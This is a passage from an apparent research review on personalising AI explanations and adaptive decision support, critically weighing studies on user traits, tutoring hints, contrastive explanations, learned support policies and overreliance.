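Cau and Spano suggest two possible reasons for the mixed results. First, need for cognition may matter mostly when people have to make an effort, for example by clicking for an explanation or answering first. The music studies fit this, but in Gajos and Mamykina's experiment the explanation appeared without any such step. Second, difficult tasks may hide the differences between people, because a loan application with 11 details is hard even for those who enjoy thinking. This could also account for the maze results. If it is right, need for cognition would be least useful on the hard decisions where people most need support. But both ideas came after the results, and nobody has tested them by varying only the effort or the difficulty.

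### Sample size and measurement

Small samples could explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Suppose researchers compare two explanations in two equal groups of users, and each person sees only one explanation. Let d be the gap between the groups in how much they gain from the first explanation over the second, and let σ be the standard deviation of people's scores. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold, the study needs about

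N = (11.2σ / d)²

people in total. If one explanation is four points better for half the users and four points worse for the rest, d is eight. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the study needs 784 people. To detect an average difference of eight points between the explanations, it would need only 196. Studies in which each person sees every version, like those of Millecamp and Chatti, can manage with fewer, but 31 is very few by any standard.

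A null result from a small study therefore does not rule out a useful crossover. Positive results from small studies also tend to overstate the effect, because a modest real effect reaches significance in a small sample only when chance exaggerates it. A designer who relied on the published effect sizes would expect too much from tailoring.

Median splits make the problem worse. Researchers who divide people into "high" and "low" treat someone just above the middle like someone at the top, and unlike someone just below it. If the trait follows a bell curve, this reduces a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.24, and the loss of precision is similar to discarding over a third of the participants. The dividing line also moves with the sample, so a system built on one study's groups could misclassify people from another. (Chatti and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using full scores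 in their tests and splitting people only to draw the graphs.)

The studies also used different questionnaires. Millecamp and colleagues measured need for cognition with 18 questions, Cau and Spano with six and Buçinca and colleagues with four, while Pitts and colleagues wrote questions about programming. Students' self-rated AI literacy did not predict how they used the chatbot's advice, whereas Khadar and colleagues found some relation between inappropriate reliance and scores on an actual test. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that using a test explains the different results, but a short test is a safer basis for tailoring than self-ratings.

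The outcome a study measures may matter most. In a music app, satisfaction is arguably the goal, so giving people the explanation they like is reasonable. For decisions with right and wrong answers, satisfaction can be a misleading measure. In the programming study, students who were more satisfied with the chatbot accepted more of its wrong suggestions (a correlation of 0.35) and less often used its advice appropriately (−0.29). Students who did not notice the errors had little reason to be dissatisfied.

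## Experiments that tailored the explanation itself

Trait studies can suggest who needs a different explanation, but to find out whether tailoring works, researchers have to compare tailored explanations with untailored ones. Few studies have done this. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, knew of only two earlier works that had designed and tested personalised explanations of an AI system's behaviour. Several more have appeared since, many of them using language models.

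### What people like and what helps them

Early experiments came from research on recommender systems and mostly measured what users liked. In 2012, Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff limited explanations of recommendations to the attributes that interested each user most. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) reports that people were more satisfied with these explanations than with untailored ones, but no more satisfied with the recommended items.

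Ten years later, Millecamp and colleagues tailored explanations of song recommendations to users' need for cognition, openness and musical expertise, all of which had mattered in their earlier studies. They varied the amount of detail (a sentence alone, or a sentence with graphs) and whether the explanation appeared with the song or only on request. According to Bahel and colleagues, people with little musical expertise preferred the sentence alone, and less open people preferred the graphs. In the talk *Personalized XAI*, Conati lists the experiment as evidence that personalisation works, though these results concern only what people preferred.

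*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) measured performance as well as preference. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city full of roadblocks. At each junction, the software suggested a turn and gave its reason as a sentence, a flowchart of true-or-false checks, or a picture with the important regions highlighted. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers told participants that a turn was wrong if the reason for it involved something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio.

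Thirty people first tried all three kinds of explanation. They liked the sentences best, and followed fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with highlighted pictures. But the kind a person preferred did not predict which kind helped that person most. For instance, people who preferred the pictures did not do best with them.

The researchers then built a system that weighs preference against performance. It keeps two records of each user, one of the kinds of explanation she says she would like to see again and one of the kinds that lead her to wrong turns. Each record gives a probability of showing each kind, and the system mixes the two:

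probability = λ × (preference probability) + (1 − λ) × (performance probability)

The value of λ depends on a neural network that predicts which way the user will turn. Suppose her preferences favour pictures (60%) over sentences (30%), while her performance favours sentences (70%) over pictures (20%). If the network predicts a 90% chance that she will turn the right way, λ is 0.9 and she will probably see a picture (56%). If it predicts a 20% chance, λ is 0.2 and she will probably see a sentence (62%).

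Another 60 people each compared this balanced version with one alternative. They followed fewer wrong suggestions with it than when the system chose explanations by their preferences alone (p = 0.02) or at random (p = 0.03). Yet they gave the preference-only version more approval during the drive.

The balanced version was not detectably better than giving everybody sentences. Silva and colleagues see an advantage in this, because designers who do not know the best kind of explanation in advance could let the system find it. But only 12 people compared the two versions, too few to show that they are equally good, and the researchers estimate that the whole study would have needed more than 240. The result also gives no reason to think that people needed different explanations. If sentences suit nearly everyone, a system that learns from each person's mistakes will come to give nearly everyone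 sentences, and it will beat a random mix without tailoring explanations to individuals.

The system also needs information on which turn is correct, both to record mistakes and to predict when one is likely. Outside a simulation, software with that information could simply recommend the correct turn.

### Getting reluctant students to read explanations

Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia first studied who benefits from explanations, then tested tailored ones. Its software teaches a method for solving constraint satisfaction problems, in which every variable needs a value and the values must obey a set of rules, as in a timetable without clashes. The method, called AC-3, takes one rule at a time and deletes the values that cannot satisfy it. Students practise on a diagram of the problem, where they can apply the method step by step, let the software run it, or start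 over.

The software gives hints to students who seem to be learning little. To build it, researchers grouped 110 earlier students by how they had used the program and how much they had learned, then extracted rules that distinguished the groups. For example, frequent resetting was typical of the group that learned less. When a new student's behaviour matches that group's, a hint might advise using the reset button less often.

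Conati and colleagues added six pages that explained the hints. Three covered why the student had received the hint, why the software predicted low learning, and where its rules came from. The other three covered how the software calculated its scores, chose the hints and ranked them. In the paper's example, the student's behaviour earns 432 of a possible 1,383 points for the group that learned less and none of the 376 points for the group that learned more. This is a lot for a student to take in while trying to learn something else.

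Of 72 students, 47 received at least one hint. Thirty of these could also open the explanations, and 24 did. The researchers compared those 24 with the 17 who had hints alone. Students who had read explanations trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again, but the two groups learned about the same amount. Between tests before and after the session, those who had read explanations made 49% of the possible improvement, against 45% for those with hints alone.

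The researchers also measured 11 traits and abilities, and three of them mattered:

- Students with a high need for cognition spent longer looking at the explanations.
- Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, while weaker readers found them more confusing.
- Less conscientious students learned more with explanations, while more conscientious students learned less.

The result for conscientiousness is the study's best reason for tailoring because it is a crossover in an outcome that matters. But it is fragile, since the p-value was 0.035 and the researchers did not correct for testing 11 characteristics. Excluding the six students who never opened an explanation also weakened the comparison, because the control group presumably included some people who would not have opened one either.

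Based on these findings, Bahel and colleagues reasoned that students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness would benefit from the explanations but would not bother to read them. So they recruited only such students, and changed how the explanations appeared but not their content. The first page now opened automatically beside each hint. If a student tried to close the explanations within 27 seconds, a box described the value of reading them and asked whether she was sure. In the first study, 27 seconds was the median time that students with a high need for cognition had spent on the explanations. A control group had the original version, with explanations on request.

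| | Explanations on request | Tailored version |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 16 | 20 |
| Went beyond the first page | 3 | 14 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Share of possible improvement achieved | 20% | 70% |

Students with the tailored version also rated their general understanding of why they received hints more highly. Opening the page automatically seems to account for most of the effect, because seven of the ten students who saw the warning box dismissed it. The tailored explanations tended to get worse ratings for confusion and distraction, though these differences were not significant. The window covered part of the problem the students were trying to solve.

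The gain in learning, 2.9 standard deviations, looks implausibly large when the paper itself calls 1.2 "very large". It is partly so large because the control group did so badly. These students could read explanations whenever they liked, yet they made less than half the progress of the students in the first study who had no explanations. Selecting for low conscientiousness may account for some of that, but small groups can also differ by chance. Bahel and colleagues report that students who looked at the explanations longer learned more (a correlation of 0.5), but they calculated this over both groups together. One group was higher on both measures, which would produce a correlation even if reading had no effect. Within the control group, the two students who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little.

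Even if the gain is real, it may not depend on the two traits. No student with high scores took part, so the experiment cannot show whether automatic explanations would have harmed such students or helped them just as much.

A different tutoring program, which teaches probability, comes closer to tailoring the content. John Wesley Hostetter and colleagues (2023) wrote one-sentence reasons for following the program's suggestions, one set for students who wanted to learn and another for students who wanted to finish efficiently. Bahel and colleagues report that these explanations improved learning. They worked by appealing to each student's motives, which helps when the suggestion is good but could be harmful when it is not.

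### Anticipating the user's mistake

An explanation can also be tailored to the mistakes a person is likely to make. Buçinca and colleagues tested contrastive explanations using characters like Natalie, a retired woman who wants to gain muscle and flexibility. These explanations depend on predicting the answer a person would give unaided.

The system describes both characters and exercises by intensity, goals, and preferences such as indoors or outdoors. It rates how well an exercise matches a character on each point, multiplies each rating by a weight, and adds up the results. The researchers estimated one set of weights from an expert's choices and another from the choices of online workers who had no help. The AI recommends the exercise that scores highest with the expert's weights. Of the remaining exercises, the one that scores highest with the workers' weights is the predicted human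 mistake.

To find the contrast, the system compares the two exercises point by point with the expert's weights. The scores here are invented:

| | Muscle | Flexibility | Indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilates (the AI's choice) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Resistance training (the likely mistake) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | +3 | 0 |

The explanation presents the negative difference as a concession and the positive one as the argument, and leaves out anything on which the two exercises are equal. The language model GPT-4 then puts these points into sentences and adds facts a reader may need, such as that pilates lengthens muscles.

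In the experiment, 628 people chose among seven exercises for each character. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of support, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14.

| Support | Followed wrong advice | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 58% | 47% |
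| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the user's own first answer | 59% | 43% |

People who saw their likely mistake discussed did significantly better at the task afterwards, by eight points, than people who saw one-sided explanations. Their accuracy while they had support was not significantly lower (56% against 58%). This result is unusual because people learned while seeing the AI's recommendation. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people learned only when the AI withheld it.

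The contrast did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people with AI support chose the best exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The study's design partly explains this. To make the AI's errors plausible, the study had it recommend the mistake people were predicted to make and contrast that with the next most likely mistake, so the comparison steered people towards the better of two bad options. A real system would not always fail in this way, but it could easily make the same mistakes as its users.

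The prediction came from a model of the average person, so this is a good uniform design rather than tailoring. It takes account of how people think as well as how the AI works. Compared with random exercises, the prediction may have added six of the eight points, though that difference was uncertain (p = 0.09).

One group did get explanations fitted to the individual. They answered first, and the explanation then addressed their answer, so the system did not have to predict it. They learned no more than people whose explanation addressed the average person's mistake, and they felt less competent and less free in their choices. Having to answer first may have caused the discomfort, so the result does not rule out a benefit from predicting each person's answer in advance. Buçinca and colleagues expect such a benefit because the online workers' choices varied widely. Answering first had reduced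 overreliance in the earlier meal experiment but did not do so here. The researchers suspect that directly rebutting a person's own answer is more persuasive, which would make a closer fit a disadvantage whenever the AI is wrong.

The experiment also gave mixed support for tailoring explanations by trait. Need for cognition made no significant difference to how much people learned from contrastive explanations. People who scored high on open-minded thinking, the habit of considering evidence against one's own view, learned more from the predicted contrast than others (52% versus 42%). But 42% is above the average for one-sided explanations, so the predicted contrast may have been the right explanation for the less open-minded group too.

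*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent system that learns from people's decisions without a hand-built list of features. People judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers trained a simulator of human decisions on such judgements, then used it to train the model that writes the explanations. People were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone and 63.8% with the trained model's explanations. On AI-written texts, they were right 60.8% of the time with those explanations and at most 50% with any of the five other kinds.

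For comparison, the researchers also trained a simulator on a language model's decisions. When that model took a participant's role, it scored 76.4% with untrained explanations, probably because it could already recognise AI-written text. A simulated reader with that ability is a poor guide to what real readers need. The explanation tested in this study is also fitted to people in general, and its gain of nearly 14 points over no explanation is larger and better established than most gains from fitting explanations to individuals.

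### Language models that rewrite for a reader

Language models have made it easy to tailor explanations to individuals, since a designer can describe the reader in the prompt. The result doesn't always suit that reader. *ELI-Why* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 wrote explanations for a given level of education, human judges thought the explanations suited that level only 50% of the time. More advanced explanations were longer and used harder words, but their measured reading levels often overlapped with those of simpler ones.

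*Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes a similar problem with explanations of automated plans, written for AI experts, subject experts or non-experts. In a construction example, judges correctly identified the intended audience for 55% of the texts written for subject experts but only 37% of those written for non-experts, where guessing would give about 33%. Even so, ratings of how well people understood the explanations tended to rise after the system adapted them. Designers who ask for a beginners' version should therefore check that beginners can tell the difference.

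Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, tested whether fitting answers to users' expertise improves their performance. They adapted an assistant for a business software platform so that novices got detailed, step-by-step answers with little jargon and experts got short, technical ones. Thirteen platform users took two timed sets of eight exam questions, one with the adapted assistant and one with the ordinary version. On questions where they consulted the assistant, novices scored 49% with the ordinary version and 56% with the adapted one, experts scored 68% and 74%, and intermediate users scored 56% and 51%.

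Each group had four or five people, and one question out of eight is worth more than 12 points to an individual, so none of these changes means much. The change in how people used the answers is more interesting. On questions they had not already known, people said the ordinary assistant gave them the answer directly 47% of the time, compared with 23% for the adapted one. They said they worked the answer out from the response 18% of the time with the ordinary assistant and 35% with the adapted one. They also reported guessing more often with the adapted one (42% against 35%). Li and colleagues found that fuller answers did not always help non-experts under time pressure, though non-experts might like them at other times, and suggest letting users adjust the answers themselves.

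In a larger study, *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training each read summaries of six reviews of medical research. For the first three, they read a plain-language summary written by an expert. For the other three, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and a language model then wrote a summary based on their questions. They understood more with the personalised summaries and rated them more highly.

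The comparison changes too many things at once. People in the personalised condition had also had a conversation about the research, which could have taught them the answers before they read the summary. The expert summaries always came first, so practice may also have helped. Nobody read a generic summary by the same model, so the study can't separate the benefit of personalising from the benefit of a different writer. The researchers also tested models that worked from readers' profiles or earlier questions, and found that these methods could introduce false statements and reinforce readers' existing biases. For example, a patient who already believes in a treatment could get an easy-to-follow summary that wrongly supports her belief.

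Tailoring explanations to what someone knows about the specific problem may be more promising than tailoring them to a general profile. Palod and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with each problem. Those who had no idea how to solve it were much better at judging the AI's answers when they also saw a reasoning trace, a summary or arguments for and against than when they saw the answer alone. A label such as "novice" would not capture how one person's familiarity varies from problem to problem.

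### The missing comparison, and decisions with more at stake

None of these experiments gave people an explanation meant for somebody with a different trait, which the test that Pashler and colleagues set for learning styles would require. To meet it, the tutoring study would also have needed students with high scores, split between automatic explanations and explanations on request. The random contrasts in the exercise task and the random choices in the driving task come closest, but the contrasts were a poor match for people in general and the choices were a haphazard mix.

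Language models make the test easy. Researchers could show half the readers summaries written for them individually and the other half summaries the same model wrote for other participants. Both groups would get fluent, personalised text, and only its fit to the reader would differ. In the driving task, a participant could likewise receive the sequence of explanations the system chose for someone else.

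The largest reported gains come from learning tasks, and they are hard to apply to a clinic or a courtroom. A student who follows a poor hint loses a few minutes. Bahel and colleagues did not examine what happens when a hint is wrong. Their students also had up to two and a half hours, whereas a doctor with 20 patients to see may not tolerate a window that opens by itself with every recommendation.

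The exercise experiment is more informative because it measured both skill and overreliance, and only skill improved. If the improvement lasted, a professional who saw such explanations every day might learn to catch errors that she now accepts. But the participants took the final test in the same session and had started from about 30% correct on a task new to most of them. A physiotherapist's mistakes would also be harder to predict from the choices of people without her training.

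## Experiments with software that learns which kind of support to give

The experiments on tailored explanations mostly varied what an explanation contained or how it appeared. Software can also choose, for each decision, whether to give a full recommendation, partial help or no help. A rule for making this choice in every situation is called a policy. Researchers have trained software to find good policies from records of people's decisions, and people supported by these policies have often made better decisions than people who always saw the AI's advice. But the policies depend on the case and the AI as well as the user, so the improvement may not come from adapting to the user.

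### Learning when to show advice

The simplest policies only decide whether to show the AI's advice. Ma and colleagues (2023) based this decision on whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right. According to *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Ma and colleagues fitted a decision tree to earlier users' decisions and let each new user edit the resulting rules.

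Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, used the person's own first answer instead. Participants read about criminal defendants and estimated each one's risk of breaking the terms of pretrial release, and an algorithm did the same. In data from an earlier experiment of this kind, the person's first estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's 66% of the time. When the person's estimate was more accurate, seeing the algorithm's made the person's estimate worse in about a third of cases.

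Noti and Chen learned a policy from 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without help. The software learned to predict whether the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth than the person's, using both estimates and the defendant's description. In the new experiment, 1,096 people each judged 50 defendants. The table shows a linear score (one minus the error) and a quadratic score (one minus the squared error), where 1 is perfect.

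| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Linear score | Quadratic score | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | – |
| Always, after a first estimate | 0.578 | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.622 | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it was truly more accurate | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72.3% |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.60 | about 0.80 | – |

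People did better with the learned policy than when they always saw the algorithm's estimate, although the policy showed it in only 37% of cases. With the policy, they beat the algorithm on the linear score but not on the quadratic one. The quadratic score is the more reliable measure because people maximise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

People also accepted a much larger share of the advice when they saw it less often. Acceptance was nearly as high when the advice appeared at random, so its rarity probably mattered more than its timing. Higher acceptance could be a drawback when the advice is wrong. Under the policy, people wrongly flagged fewer defendants who kept to the terms than they did with constant advice (23% against 38%), but they missed more of those who broke them (51% against 42%).

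The software in this experiment used the same policy for everyone, and that policy responded only to the estimate a person had just made. A designer can therefore get some of the benefit of adaptive support without measuring any traits, provided that users are willing to make an estimate first.

### How the exercise software learns a policy

The software in the exercise study chooses among the four forms of support that Daniel's case illustrated. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues describe its training in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a later version of their paper. In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. "Offline" means it learns from data researchers had already collected, so it does not experiment on its later users.

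The software describes each situation, or state, by five things:

- the user's need for cognition, high or low
- the concept that decides the question, which is intensity, goal, medical condition or safety
- the AI's uncertainty, which has two levels
- the user's skill on this concept so far, meaning whether she has answered at least about 60% of earlier questions on it correctly
- her knowledge at the start, meaning whether she got most of the three opening questions right.

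This makes 64 possible states. In each one, the software can show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation only, help on demand, or nothing. To represent the AI's uncertainty, the researchers told the software whether the AI was right on that question. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and it matters a great deal.

The reward for each choice is

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise. The learning outcome, d, is 1 if she later answers a test question on the same concept correctly without help. The designer sets λ between 0, where only accuracy on the current question counts, and 1, where only learning counts.

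The software keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every form of support a in every state s. After each recorded answer, it updates the value by a rule called Q-learning:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α determines how much one answer changes the value. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best support in the next state, and γ determines how much that future value counts.

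Buçinca and colleagues set both λ and γ to 0 when they optimised for accuracy. Suppose the table gives explanation-only support a value of 0.60 in some state, and a user who receives it in that state answers correctly. With α at 0.1, the value rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64. A wrong answer would lower it to 0.54. After 200 passes through the data, the policy picks the support with the highest value in each state.

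In the learning version, they set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99, so the values also include rewards from later questions. If the current value is 8, the user passes the later test and the best value in the next state is 8.5, the new value is 8 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 8.5 − 8), or about 8.14. The accuracy version counts only the reward from the current question. In effect, it compares how often people were right with each form of support in each state, which a careful tally could do almost as well.

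The data came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions with randomly chosen support. Each combination of state and support had a mean of about 13 records and a median of nine. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so combinations where it was wrong had six or seven records on average. The researchers also assigned "no help" less often than the other forms. An average of nine right-or-wrong answers can easily be 15 percentage points off, so some of the policy's choices must reflect chance. The signal for learning was even weaker, because each test had one question per concept and a guess would be right half the time.

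### Two tests with new users

In the first test, 316 people answered six questions without support, then 21 with it, then six without it. The AI was right on 15 of the 21, or 71.4%, as in the example of Users A and B. Each person received either the accuracy policy or the learning policy for their level of need for cognition, or saw a recommendation and explanation with all 21 questions.

Both groups answered more accurately with the accuracy policy than with the standard design. People high in need for cognition got 75% right rather than 67%, and people low in need for cognition got 70% rather than 65%. The high group also achieved complementarity, because its 75% was above both the AI's 71.4% and the 59% that such people scored alone.

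The learning policy was less successful in its aim of improving learning. Among people low in need for cognition, those who had received support from the learning policy scored 66% on later questions without help, compared with 56% for the accuracy policy (p = 0.02). But those who had seen the standard design scored 64%, so the accuracy policy may have reduced learning more than the learning policy improved it. Among people high in need for cognition, the policy made no significant difference to learning.

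The second test had 964 people and more conditions. The AI was right on 11 of 15 questions, or 73.3%. Some people saw only explanations, some received a random form of support on each question, and some received support chosen by a combined policy that gave accuracy and learning equal weight.

| Support in the second test | Accuracy with support, high group | Accuracy with support, low group | Later accuracy alone, high group | Later accuracy alone, low group |
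|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 77% | 63% | 62% |
| Combined policy | 72% | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| Learning policy | 67% | 68% | 60% | 62% |
| Random support | 68% | 68% | 65% | 62% |
| Explanation only | 69% | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 69% | 67% | 63% | 58% |

The accuracy policy again beat the standard design and the other two uniform or random conditions. Random support did no better than the standard design, so variety alone does not explain the gain. But the learning policy no longer led to more learning than the accuracy policy in either group.

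Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the second test gave people too little practice, because it had fewer questions with support. They also know of only one form of support that earlier research had shown to improve learning, which left the software with few good options. In the earlier version of the paper, they also say that the explanations taught facts about exercises but not how to weigh a person's goals against her preferences.

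Harvard SEAS reports that the policies enabled complementarity "in many cases". The paper reports it for one group in each test, the high group in the first and the low group in the second. The achievement is also weaker than it sounds, because the software had information about when the AI was wrong. With only two sets to choose from, it could have recommended the better one every time and scored 100%. The AI alone scored 71.4% only because it could not use that information.

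### Why explanations alone raised both learning and overreliance

In the first test, people chose the wrong set on 72% of the AI's mistakes when they saw only an explanation, compared with 63% when they also saw the recommendation. Yet for people low in need for cognition, the learning policy most often chose explanation-only support, and this policy led to better learning than the accuracy policy. This is puzzling if overreliance comes from a lack of engagement, because people who learn more should then overrely less. In the first test, the correlation between how much people learned and how much they overrelied was only 0.008.

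The second test allowed a fairer comparison, because some people saw only explanations throughout. In the low group, these people learned more than people with the standard design (66% against 58% on the later questions), but they also chose the wrong set on more of the AI's mistakes (76% against 59%). Buçinca and colleagues had predicted both differences, and both were significant (p = 0.04). However, learning did not differ significantly when they compared all the conditions together, so the learning result needs repeating.

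Judging by the averages, explanations alone also made the low group more accurate when the AI was right (about 87% versus 76%). People followed the AI's hints more in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that each explanation was close to a recommendation, because it praised an exercise from one of the two sets. Users may be less inclined to doubt an implied answer they have worked out themselves.

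The explanations were true even when the AI was wrong, so a remark about running could teach a user something useful for a later question and still mislead her about Daniel. People can therefore think about an explanation and learn from it, yet still be misled by it. Gajos and Mamykina had earlier found that explanations without recommendations improve learning, but the AI in their experiments was always right, so this problem could not have appeared.

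Trust was a poor sign of good support here as well. In the second test, people who trusted the AI's suggestions more also accepted more of its mistakes, with correlations of 0.28 in the high group and 0.32 in the low group.

### How much of the gain depends on knowing the person

The policies give some indication of what the software adapted to. Each level of need for cognition had 16 states in which the AI was right and 16 in which it was wrong. The table counts the states in which the accuracy policy chose each form of support.

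| Accuracy policy's choice | AI right, high group | AI right, low group | AI wrong, high group | AI wrong, low group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Explanation only | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Help on demand | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| No help | 1 | 0 | 13 | 6 |

When the AI was right, the policy was nearly the same for people high and low in need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the high group usually got no help, and the low group got either no help or help on demand. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the low group usually didn't open the on-demand help. In the training data, they clicked to see it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the high group.

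To test whether need for cognition mattered, the researchers shuffled the "high" and "low" labels among participants 1,000 times and trained new policies each time. The accuracy policies for the real groups did not differ significantly more than those for the shuffled groups (p = 0.10), but the learning policies did (p = 0.002). For the low group, the learning policy chose explanation only in 16 of 32 states and a recommendation with an explanation in three. For the high group, it chose explanation only in one state and a recommendation with an explanation in 17.

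That suggests the best support for learning depends on a person's need for cognition, but the evidence comes only from the data used to train the policies. When new people used the learning policies, neither group learned significantly more than with the standard design. Nobody received the policy meant for the other group, so the tests could not show whether each group learns more with its own policy than with the other's.

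No group in either test had a policy that adapted to the AI's uncertainty alone, either. Rough arithmetic suggests how well one might have done. With the standard design in the second test, the low group got 67% right overall and 41% right when the AI was wrong, which implies about 76.5% when it was right. Suppose the software hid the recommendation whenever the AI was wrong, and people then scored 59%, as the high group did alone in the first test. Their overall accuracy would be

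0.733 × 76.5% + 0.267 × 59% ≈ 72%

This is half of the rise from 67% to the learned policy's 77%. For the high group, the same rule would give about 73%, which is two thirds of the way from 69% to 75%. In the first test, a similar calculation accounts for almost the whole gain. Not all of the remainder comes from personalisation, because the policies also adapted to the concept in each question. These estimates are uncertain, since the group averages had standard errors of around three points and unaided accuracy may have differed between the tests. Still, personalisation probably produced less than half of the gain in accuracy, and its contribution could be close to zero.

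Buçinca and colleagues also trained versions of the policy without the user's record on the concept and her initial knowledge. These versions gave either a recommendation with an explanation or no help more often than the full policy did. The researchers conclude that the two variables help fit support to the user. But leaving them out also merges states, so each choice is based on more data, and the extra variety in the full policy could partly be noise. They did not test the simpler versions on people, which would have been expensive.

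A real system has only an estimate of whether the AI is right, and this makes withholding advice less useful. Let u be the user's accuracy without help, c her accuracy when she sees correct advice, and w her accuracy when she sees wrong advice. Hiding the advice improves her chances only if the probability that the AI is right is below

(u − w) / (c − w)

With the figures above, this threshold is (59 − 41) / (76.5 − 41), or about 51%. An AI whose confidence is accurate recommends the more likely of two options, so its chance of being right is never below 50%. Hiding the recommendation would almost never help, and most of the gain from withholding it would disappear.

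The threshold is higher for a more skilled user. If she could get 70% right alone and the other figures stayed the same, the software should hide any advice with less than an 82% chance of being right. It would then help to know how well the user does the task, as in the approach of Ma and colleagues. Need for cognition is not in the formula, so it matters only if it changes one of the three accuracies.

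### A separate policy for each person

Buçinca and colleagues learned policies from one set of people and applied them to others. Bhatt and colleagues built a system called Modiste that starts with no information about a user and learns a policy for her alone while she works. For each new case, one version finds the most similar cases she has already done and checks how often she was wrong with each form of support. It then picks the form with the lowest error rate, making some allowance for forms it has seldom tried. If she was wrong on one of five similar biology questions when she saw a language model's answer, and on three of five when she worked alone, the system would probably show her the model's answer on the next one.

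They compared this with fixed support and with a policy that varied by case but was the same for everyone. This shared policy was a majority vote of ten policies the system had learned from earlier participants. Comparing against it separates adapting to the person from adapting to the case, which is close to the comparison missing from the exercise study.

In one task, people identified animals in 100 images, either alone, with a model's prediction or with a summary of other people's answers. Modiste led to fewer errors than the shared policy, a majority vote, and every kind of fixed support (p < 0.001), though only five people used each version. The researchers had corrupted the images so that the model was reliable for deer and cats, and other people's answers were reliable for horses and frogs. Because this was true for every user, a shared policy that had learned the pattern well should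 have done about as well as a personal one. Modiste may therefore have done better only because the majority vote was a poor policy.

The other task had more room for personal differences. Fifty people answered 60 questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from an early language model. People using Modiste did better than people working alone, but no better than people who always saw the model's answers or used the shared policy. Most people were better off with the model. It was weak only at mathematics, where Modiste often learned to hide its answers from people who were good at the subject. Current models rarely fail at elementary mathematics, so this reason for hiding answers has largely disappeared.

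The system learned different policies for different people. Some of that variation was probably due to chance, since 60 questions spread over four topics and two forms of support leave only seven or eight for each combination. Bhatt and colleagues also ran simulations based on the measured strengths of 20 real people. The personal policy came closer than the shared policy to each simulated user's best possible performance when the best form of support varied by topic, but personalising gained nothing when the form of support made no difference.

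The main results count only each person's last ten answers, after the system had finished most of its learning, so they leave out the errors people made while it was still trying forms of support that did not suit them. Those errors are harmless in a quiz, but a doctor's first 50 patients matter as much as the next ten. Like the exercise software, the system also needs feedback after each decision on whether the user was right, and at work that feedback often comes too late.

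## Experiments that adapted support to a user's trust or overreliance

The exercise software classified people by a questionnaire they answered beforehand. Other experiments have adapted support as people used the AI, based on whether they were following its advice or how much they said they trusted it.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested an early form of adaptive support with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could inspect a road image themselves or leave it to the drone, which was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. The software showed a warning when a participant chose the drone in bad weather and had already done so at one of the previous two checkpoints. Among the 116 participants, those who got no warnings kept relying on the drone, even though the screen always showed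 its current reliability. Warnings changed participants' choices, and one of the four kinds of warning significantly improved sensitivity, a measure of how well someone tells real signals from noise.

### Overreliance under time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had participants play a doctor who must quickly prescribe medicine to sick aliens. The screen listed each alien's symptoms and the rules for choosing a medicine. For example, an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needs tranquilizers. Some rules required an extra step, such as inferring low blood pressure from brain fog. The best medicine scored one point and a second-best one half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, averaging 0.70 points per alien.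 Participants saw its advice before answering, after a first answer, never, or in a random mixture of these.

In an experiment with 316 people, some had on-screen timers and some did not. Among people who always saw the advice first, the timers cut the time per alien from 76 to 41 seconds. They also raised overreliance, which here includes following second-best advice, from 41% to 59%.

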